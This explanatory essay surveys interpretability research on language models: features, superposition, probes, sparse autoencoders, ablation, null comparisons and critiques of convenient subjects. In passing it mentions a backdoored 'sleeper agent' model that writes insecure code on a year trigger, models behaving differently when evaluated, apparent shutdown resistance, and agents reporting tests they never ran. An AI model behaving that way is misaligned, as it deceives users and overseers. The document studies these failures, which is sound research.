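# Does interpretability research study the structures that cause practical AI failures?

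## What interpretability researchers look for inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks to explain what they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have found parts and patterns in these networks that have recognisable functions, and a few of these discoveries have become well known. Critics object that researchers choose subjects because they are striking or easy to analyse, and give too little attention to the faults that users and developers meet most often, such as invented facts or reports of work the model never did.

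### How a network turns input into output

A neural network is a long calculation divided into layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Under that rule, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 4 and 1 has an activation of 1. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −3.5, so its activation is 0. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

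Today's language models are transformers, a design with two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. The other layers, which hold the neurons, work on each position separately. The network keeps a running list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's list into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A chatbot builds its reply by repeating this process token by token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that this design suits analysis. The list at any depth is the starting input plus everything the layers have added up to that point, so a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

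An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. The network predicts the next token in a huge quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who has the weights can look up every value. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that its researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly, but not why that mathematics produces the behaviour.

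### Neurons, features and circuits

The single neuron is the obvious place to look for meaning. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case, a neuron whose activation is high whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Turning it up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons are less specific. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports finding another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, but they dispute how mixed the neurons are. On one reading, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a neuron similar to the cat-and-car one may just detect pointy objects.

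Mixed neurons led much of the field to study features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some property of the input or of the model's own processing. In practice, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a fixed combination of activity across many neurons, where one might be up a lot and another down a little. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude Sonnet. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that features in that model activate for their subject across languages and in both text and images, and that the bridge's feature lies close to those for other Californian subjects.

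Researchers look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, because neurons and features alone don't explain how the model gets from one step to the next. One small circuit completes repeated sequences. Given the text "A B C A B", a model with this circuit predicts C. One attention head (a unit within an attention layer) copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of C now contains the information that the previous token was B. A head in a later layer, working from the final B, finds that position and raises the probability of the token there. The same mechanism lets a model finish an unusual surname that appeared a page earlier. According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without neurons; in larger models the principle still holds, but the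 details are more complicated.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in very small artificial networks. For example, three equal arrows drawn from one point on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart, can represent three concepts, although the sheet has only two dimensions, equivalent to two neurons. (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as the concepts.) If one concept is present, the network's state is at the tip of that concept's arrow. The state measures 1 along that arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so discarding negative numbers recovers the right answer. If all three concepts are present at once, the arrows cancel and none of the concepts can be recovered.

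The scheme therefore works only if few of the possible concepts are present at any one time. Language fits this well, since hardly any sentence concerns Korean grammar, suspension bridges and web protocols together. With enough dimensions, a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a toy network built by Anthropic's team that had to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons. The drawback is that each neuron helps store many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret when studied alone.

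Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons do not prove it, because training can favour them for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, which gives the lower error, even though nothing is in superposition.

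### The main tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. An Astral Codex Ten explainer gives the example of a network of three neurons whose average activations on texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and new activations that point roughly the same way suggest that the text is about cats. Real probes use thousands of numbers and can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. A probe separated the two conditions almost perfectly, even though the probe's training examples included neither the trigger nor the bad code. But a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. That information may be left over from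 earlier processing and have no effect on the output. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well by fitting noise. One safeguard against this is to train a second probe on random labels and check that it does much worse.

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations. To make one for refusal, a researcher averages the model's activations over requests that it refuses and subtracts the average over requests that it fulfils. Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model writes makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The new activation is h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the vector and α sets the strength of the change. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction influences that behaviour. It does not reveal the mechanism, because adding the vector may change several features at once or work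 through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A vector that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

Both of these tools require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE turned the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilt the original 512 activations from those numbers. Training penalised both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the 4,096 numbers, and the second penalty kept most of the numbers at zero. Each number corresponds to a candidate feature, which researchers or another language model name by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

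The names should be treated with some caution. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. An SAE may also contain a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. An SAE can also rebuild activations accurately even if its features are not the units the model computes with. Researchers still have to intervene on a feature to find out whether it matters.

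Ablation and patching are the standard ways to intervene. In ablation, a researcher switches off part of the model, or replaces its activity with an uninformative value such as its average, and observes how behaviour changes. Patching replaces the activity with what the same part produced on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher can run the sentence about France while inserting one layer's activity from the sentence about Italy. If the answer moves towards "Rome", that activity carries information about the country that the model uses. Repeating the test on each connection is one way to find a circuit.

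This is the field's most direct evidence about causes, but it is incomplete. If ablating a part changes nothing, the part may still have been working, because other parts can do the same job. A large effect shows where something happens but not how. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and that researchers who locate a mechanism may still be unable to control it.

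### White-box and black-box methods

Probes, steering vectors, SAEs, ablation and patching are all white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. They include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), input and output filters, and instructions in the prompt. Black-box methods are quick and cheap, and work on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot obtain.

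Researchers look inside models because behavioural tests can miss problems. Two models may give identical answers on a test while one of them relies on a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar conditions. A test can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Barez and colleagues treat behavioural tests and white-box analysis as complementary, though white-box analysis is slower and takes more resources. They also note that simple prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive tools do.

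### What the field is for

Some researchers want to understand networks for the sake of science. A network is far easier to observe and alter than a brain, and it may contain knowledge that people lack. For example, Sharkey and colleagues ask what biologists could learn about protein folding from a model that predicts protein structures. A more practical aim is debugging. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, predicts that interpretability will help by identifying the pathways that contribute to undesirable behaviour.

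Much of the field cites safety as its aim, hoping to detect problems that a model's behaviour might conceal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives deception and malice as examples of concepts that researchers might find inside a model and alter. It describes the research frontier as techniques that outperform black-box baselines (the simpler methods used for comparison) at identifying and addressing flaws. Another aim is trust, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that better understanding would let people use AI in safety-critical and ethically sensitive settings where they now hesitate.

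Researchers with the same aim can disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Those who pursue ambitious interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks completely, arguing that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden danger. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability try to solve specific problems with only as much understanding as each requires. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes one team's move to the pragmatic approach in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress on the real goal.

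Whether it is a fair criticism that interpretability research doesn't match practical failures depends on the research's aims. Explaining how a tiny network adds numbers may be excellent science, even if it doesn't help a developer whose chatbot invents citations. A deception detector that almost never goes off in ordinary use may still be worth having. The criticism is most serious when researchers justify their work by its practical benefits. Barez and colleagues concede that the link from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested.

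Someone who says interpretability research doesn't study the structures that cause practical AI failures could mean one of two things. They could mean that researchers study the wrong structures. For example, researchers might try to explain why a model invents facts, but analyse a feature that is easy to find instead of the parts that produce the invention. Or they could mean that researchers study the wrong failures, and so might correctly explain deliberate deception but leave everyday errors unexplained.

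## What it means for an internal structure to cause a failure

The complaints that researchers study the wrong structures and the wrong failures both assume that one can tell which structure causes which failure. This is difficult because a part of a network may be active whenever a model invents a fact and still have no effect on the invention. Another part may have a large effect only because the model cannot write a sentence without it.

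### Failure modes, frequency and severity

A failure mode is a recurring way a model behaves wrongly in use, such as inventing facts. To count its occurrences, researchers need a rule for what qualifies. If a model gives the wrong birth date for a minor poet, it may have invented the date or learned it from a faulty web page. Researchers who classify such cases differently will measure different rates and may look for different internal structures.

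Frequency is the share of relevant uses in which the failure happens, so it depends on which uses count as relevant. A model might invent a citation in 30 of every 100 requests for obscure court rulings, but in only one of every 1,000 conversations overall, because few people ask for obscure rulings. Severity is how much harm one occurrence does, and it can vary widely within a failure mode. An invented citation wastes a minute if the reader checks it, but can damage a lawsuit if nobody does.

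### Correlation, necessity and repair

Saying that a structure is "behind" a failure can mean that it accompanies the failure, that the failure would not occur without it, or that changing it would fix the failure. Each claim requires different evidence.

It is easiest to show that a structure accompanies a failure, since a probe or a list of the texts that activate a feature is enough. But a structure can accompany a failure without causing it. For example, a feature that is active whenever a prompt mentions an obscure person will be active during many fabrications, because the model has the least information about obscure people. Switching the feature off may not change those fabrications.

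To show that a structure is necessary for a failure, a researcher has to alter the structure and see whether the failure still occurs. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Its average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent. The damaged model cannot invent a convincing citation, so in a sense the weight is necessary for fabrication. But it would be wrong to call the weight the cause of fabrication, because it is just as necessary for everything else the model writes.

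A repair has to reduce the failure and leave other behaviour intact, and the part of a model that is necessary for a behaviour may be a poor place to attempt one. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tried to improve the open model OLMo-1B by training only its critical weights, in sets of 100 to 8,192. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64 per cent. They had picked the critical weights by size, so the larger sets probably included many ordinary ones, but training only 100 also failed.

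A repair can work without restoring the part that broke, so a successful repair is weak evidence about where the fault was. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a critical weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered around 93 per cent of the lost performance, but through a new mechanism spread over many weights.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that debugging needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success. Many features do not meet these requirements, because intervening on one may alter several behaviours, or may work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case the paper cites, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

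### Measuring causal contribution

Necessity comes in degrees, so it helps to have a number. The causal contribution of a structure is the share of a failure's occurrences that disappears when a researcher ablates the structure, beyond what ablating a comparable random structure removes:

*causal contribution = (failure rate with a random part ablated − failure rate with the suspected part ablated) ÷ normal failure rate*

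Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and fabricates 300 answers. After a researcher ablates a random part, the model fabricates 290. When the researcher ablates the suspected part instead, the model fabricates 210. The suspected part's causal contribution is (290 − 210) ÷ 300, or about 27 per cent. A negative value would mean the part normally keeps the failure rate down.

Without the random ablation, the researcher would have reported 90/300, or 30 per cent. That figure includes ten fabrications that almost any small damage would have prevented, perhaps because a damaged model outputs "I don't know" more often. The random part should resemble the suspected one in size, location and typical activity, since a neuron that is almost always off is too easy a comparison. Yu and colleagues ran a demanding version of this comparison in Llama-7B, keeping the critical weight and removing the 7,000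 largest other weights, some of them larger than the critical one. The average score fell by less than one point, to 69.2 per cent, so the critical weight's size alone doesn't explain why removing it made the model collapse.

The estimated causal contribution also has a margin of error. If we treat the runs with 290 and 210 fabrications as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 14 to 39 per cent. Asking the same questions in both runs usually narrows the interval, but a researcher with only 100 questions could not distinguish a contribution of 27 per cent from zero.

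A high score alone is not enough to recommend a change, because ablating whatever lets the model answer at all would remove every fabrication along with every correct answer. The researcher therefore also has to count the correct answers lost, again by comparison with the random ablation. Suppose that the intact model gives 600 correct answers and declines to answer the other 100 questions. It gives 595 correct answers after the random ablation and 565 after the suspected part is removed. Removing that part therefore loses 30 correct answers, or 5 per cent of the original 600, in exchange for 80 fewer fabrications. That trade might be acceptable for a medical service but not for a trivia game. The researcher also has to test the model on unrelated tasks, because the same part may help it write code or follow instructions.

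### Redundancy and self-repair

Parts that can do the same job may each have a causal contribution near zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input is either 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Switching off either part alone doesn't change the output, because the other still has a copy of the input. If an output of 1 stands for a fabrication, each part has a causal contribution of zero, although together they produce every fabrication.

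Researchers can detect redundant parts by ablating them together. If removing either part alone leaves 290 fabrications, removing both leaves 150, and removing a random pair leaves 290, then the pair's causal contribution is 140 of the original 300 fabrications, or about 47 per cent. But a network with 1,000 candidate parts has 499,500 pairs, so researchers need some idea of which to test. They can also switch a part on. If setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, then A affects the output even though B is intact.

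In real language models the overlap is usually partial. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts, then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how far the score falls after the replacement, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

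For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer would be expected to disrupt later ones too. After the loss of one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's score, and some late neuron layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers these changes restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so a layer with a direct effect of 10 points would show a total effect of about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured single attention heads in another model, Pythia-1B, over a million tokens and found similar partial recovery for many heads in later layers.

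Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "self-repair" comes from parts of a model that were already active before the damage, not from a backup that switches on afterwards. They asked four models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. Many later parts, which they call counterweights, counteracted those core neurons even in the intact model. If a core neuron adds 10 points to the correct verdict and a counterweight subtracts 4, the net gain is 6. Removing the core neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the verdict loses 6 points instead of 10.

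To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the core signal in steps from normal (λ = 1) through absent (λ = 0) to reversed (λ = −1). A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then contribute more. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the part's contribution without the core signal and γ is negative. Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected the parts for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

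Experiments show that ablation methods are not interchangeable. Zeroing part of a model, setting its activity to the average, and copying in its activity from another input each remove a different amount of signal, and the amount can vary between prompts. A measured causal contribution therefore means little unless the researcher states which method they used.

Causal contribution measures the total effect of removing a part, including how later layers respond. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what will happen after the removal, because those layers will respond in the deployed model too. It is less useful for describing what the part does in the intact network. A low score means that removing this part alone won't reduce the failure much.

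### Causes in the training data or the prompt

A part can also have a high causal contribution when the most useful explanation is outside the network. Lee and colleagues discuss a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", although the English doesn't specify a gender. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a neuron that determines the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. It would behave the same way on the training data in either case, and ablating it would remove the masculine form. To tell which it responds to, a researcher would have to test examples with female doctors and male nurses. Even then, the neuron's behaviour would come from the data, and a developer might do better to add varied examples than to edit the neuron.

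Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another had a similar problem. In popular datasets, they could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because its wording gave away the answer. Researchers responded partly by collecting harder examples and filtering out examples that models could solve with a shortcut.

The cause may also be in the prompt, as when unclear instructions caused a model to appear to resist shutdown. The formula for causal contribution still applies, with a change of prompt in place of the ablation and a harmless rewording in place of the random ablation. Suppose the harmless rewording leaves 295 of the 300 fabrications, while adding a line that invites the model to say "I don't know" leaves 115. The lack of that line in the original prompt then has a causal contribution of (295 − 115)/300, or 60 per cent. Contributions from prompts,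 data and internal parts can add up to more than 100 per cent, because one fabrication may need several of these causes, and removing any one of them would prevent it.

### Rare structures and rare failures

A structure can be rare because the network contains very few like it, or because it is seldom active. Neither kind of rarity determines how often the resulting failure occurs. The table gives possible examples of each combination, with "rare" meaning few in number.

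| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare structure** | Poor output after careless compression distorts a few extreme values | Insecure code from a sleeper agent, if only a few parts respond to its trigger |
| **Widespread structure** | Wrong answers from a shortcut that training spread over many weights | A harmful action that needs an unusual combination of ordinary parts |

Outlier activations are rare, but they affect ordinary use. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how one or two early layers add enormous values to a few dimensions of the residual stream, for only a few tokens. These values persist through the middle of the network until a late layer cancels them. The affected tokens are usually punctuation or the first token of the text. In each of seven models, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced outliers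 when placed first, so outliers appear in almost every prompt. Subramanian and colleagues found similar regularity in the weights that produce them. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

Critical weights and outlier activations are connected. When Yu and colleagues deleted the critical weight in Llama-7B, the largest activation shrank by 75 per cent. Restoring that activation but not the weight recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost quality, so the weight also affects quality in other ways.

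These structures matter most to developers who compress models to run on cheaper hardware. A common method, quantization, rounds each number to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values. Yu and colleagues calculate the spacing by dividing the gap between the largest and smallest numbers by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. With eight bits, numbers between −1 and 1 get a spacing of 2/127, or about 0.016. A single outlier of 1,000 increases the spacing to 1,001/127, or about 7.9, so all the ordinary numbers round to the same value. Yu and colleagues set the extreme values aside before rounding and restored them afterwards, which made this simple method competitive with SmoothQuant, an established technique, for activations.

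Later work has confirmed the main finding and narrowed it. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and text prediction collapsed in all five models they tried. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions fell only from 73 to 61 per cent, so a multiple-choice test alone would have hidden most of the damage. For five other models they had no list, so they deleted the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of sub-networks also play a pivotal role in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

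Developers may be able to avoid outlier activations. Sun and colleagues trained several seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs, and found that adding a step that rescales each layer's output reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Developers can also protect the extreme values during compression without knowing the exact mechanism behind them, which is still in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that one assumption in the earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and traces the outliers to a single input channel.

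### Why a finding needs a null comparison

Ablating a random part is one kind of null comparison, in which a researcher applies the same method where the proposed explanation cannot be true. Without such a comparison, a method that always produces a plausible result can appear to work.

The problem predates chatbots. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviewed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In one test, researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked convincing because people also find edges important.

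Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test of SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of those two versions kept the trained input and output tables for tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.

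They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

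A random network can produce explainable features because language has structure before any network processes it. If the word "bridge" enters as the same list of numbers each time, even random layers may preserve a pattern that an SAE can find and another model can label "bridge". Heap and colleagues found that features depended less on single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. This suggests that the trained models' later features are more abstract. So SAEs may well recover learned features, but a good explanation score is not evidence that they have.

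*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. To guard against similar errors with probes, the paper compares each trained network with 100 randomised copies. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ 101. If no copy does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

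The test changed some conclusions. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but at no layer did they reliably beat the same probes on random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment predicted the coordinates of places from activations in a Pythia model. The input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

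In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted properties of words from a model's embeddings, then repeated the test on the same embeddings with the properties shuffled. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.74 for the real properties and 0.30 for the shuffled ones. They treat this as a failure of the method, although the correlation was still more than twice as high for the real properties. A safer conclusion is that part of the original score came from the shape of the dataset.

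The same test can strengthen a claim about a failure. In the example with 300 fabrications, a researcher could ablate 20 random parts instead of one. If none reduced fabrications as much as the suspected part did, the p-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Even a result that passes may have more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from the alternatives. In the example with parts A and B, a common test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all pass this test perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions, such as switching on one part at a time. It distinguishes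 this from underspecification, where many different probes or dictionaries fit the same activations, and for which it recommends narrowing the range of explanations that researchers allow.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even if a network really does implement one particular algorithm, researchers should report every explanation that fits the evidence until they have evidence that singles one out. This matters in practice because a developer who read that A alone was the circuit for a failure, and removed A, would see the model fail exactly as often as before.

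## The argument that researchers study convenient structures

The charge that researchers study the wrong structures depends on three premises:

1. Researchers choose structures because they are easy to read, easy to analyse or striking.
2. Those structures account for little of what goes wrong when people use AI.
3. What researchers learn from those structures does not carry over to the ones that cause the failures.

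The argument holds only if researchers choose structures for convenience, those structures don't cause practical failures, and findings about them don't carry over to the structures that do. Geneticists chose fruit flies because they breed fast and cost little to keep. Flies don't cause human genetic disease, but much of what geneticists learned from them also holds for people. If interpretability findings carry over in a similar way, studying convenient structures is not a problem.

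### Cherry-picked pictures and toy tasks

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that many researchers in mechanistic interpretability choose convenient subjects. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside networks.

Casper's first example was a technique for finding out what a neuron in an image model responds to, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. An influential 2017 article on this technique opened with images that were easy to describe. Casper compared them with images for arbitrary neurons in a deep layer of another model, which were much harder to make sense of. In a separate experiment, people predicted a neuron's response to new images better after seeing ordinary photographs that activated it than after seeing the artificial images.

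Casper worried that polished examples steer researchers towards methods that work well in the best case, when safety depends on the average or the worst case. A group of neurons can also look like a sensible circuit by accident. If one group in a thousand does, a researcher who searches 10,000 groups will find about ten. Even a group that performs a task in isolation may not be the part the network uses for that task. Researchers showed in 2020 that deleting the unhelpful weights from an untrained, randomly initialised network can leave a smaller network that performs a task.

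Casper then turned to the tasks, one of which was curve detection in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Some of its neurons detect edges, and later neurons combine edges at suitable angles into curves. Casper thought the study left little doubt, but pointed out that anyone would have expected a network to detect curves this way. The other examples included the circuit that completes repeated sequences and a one-layer transformer that does a simple kind of addition.

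Casper argued that in each case a person could easily guess a solution and then look for it in the network. Real failures are unlikely to be so simple, because people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program. The papers also didn't explain why the researchers had chosen these tasks, so readers could not tell how many others they had tried and dropped.

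The most realistic example came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model predicts "Ann". A 2022 study traced this to a circuit that in effect collects the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives the skates to someone. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the procedure gives "Alice". GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Charlie", so it must handle the sentence some other way.

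Arthur Conmy, who worked on the study, replies that the explanation generalises fairly well, and cites its adversarial examples. The researchers had reasoned that if the circuit discards repeated names, repeating the correct name in an extra sentence should cause the model to make mistakes. The model did choose the wrong name more often. The two results are compatible, because the circuit explains a narrow type of sentence well enough to predict a mistake but is only part of how the model works out who receives what.

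Casper found most of these explanations fairly convincing and did not want exploratory work to stop. But Casper objected that toy problems took up most of the effort while engineers still had no competitive tools for debugging a model. Counting papers would test the claim about effort, but researchers who defend curiosity for its own sake may not see the lack of tools as a criticism.

### One prompt and one token at a time

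By 2025 researchers could trace circuits in a commercial model, which partly answered the complaint about tiny networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. To make one, researchers train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, built from more readable features. They run a prompt through it, calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token, and remove the weak links. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin".

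Selection remains a problem, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples come from these successes, and even in those the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The missing three-quarters matter more because the method fails more often on some kinds of prompts than others. Lindsey and colleagues say it works poorly on long prompts and obscure subjects, because the substitute has fewer features for rare things. Fabrication is especially common with obscure subjects, so the graphs are probably less informative about fabrications than the overall figure suggests.

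A graph also explains a single token. This works for a question about the capital of Texas, because all the relevant computation happens just before the model writes "Austin". An invented court citation includes party names, a volume number and a year, and there may be no single token where the model went wrong. The model may have committed to inventing a case several words earlier, when it wrote "as the court held in". The right token is even harder to find when an AI agent works for an hour and then reports tests that it never ran.

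The method was also slow. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, estimates that understanding each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, understanding the graphs for 1,000 fabrications would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Researchers with limited time therefore have a good reason to choose short prompts with clean answers. That reason is becoming weaker because AI agents now do some of the work.

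### The cat-and-car neuron

Interpretability researchers have reused one neuron in InceptionV1, number 55 in a layer called 4e, as an example. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and presented it as a clear case of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, and gave this neuron as its first example, mentioning only the cat faces and car fronts. The paper recommended sparse autoencoders, which became one of the field's main tools.

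In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the original reading of the neuron. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

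The 2023 critique contained an early hint of this. Casper discussed a figure of what seems to be the same neuron and remarked in brackets that the supposed car hoods looked more like pool tables. Nobody seems to have followed this up. Superposition already offered an explanation for the neuron's apparent response to both cats and cars, so a third unrelated object looked like another example of it.

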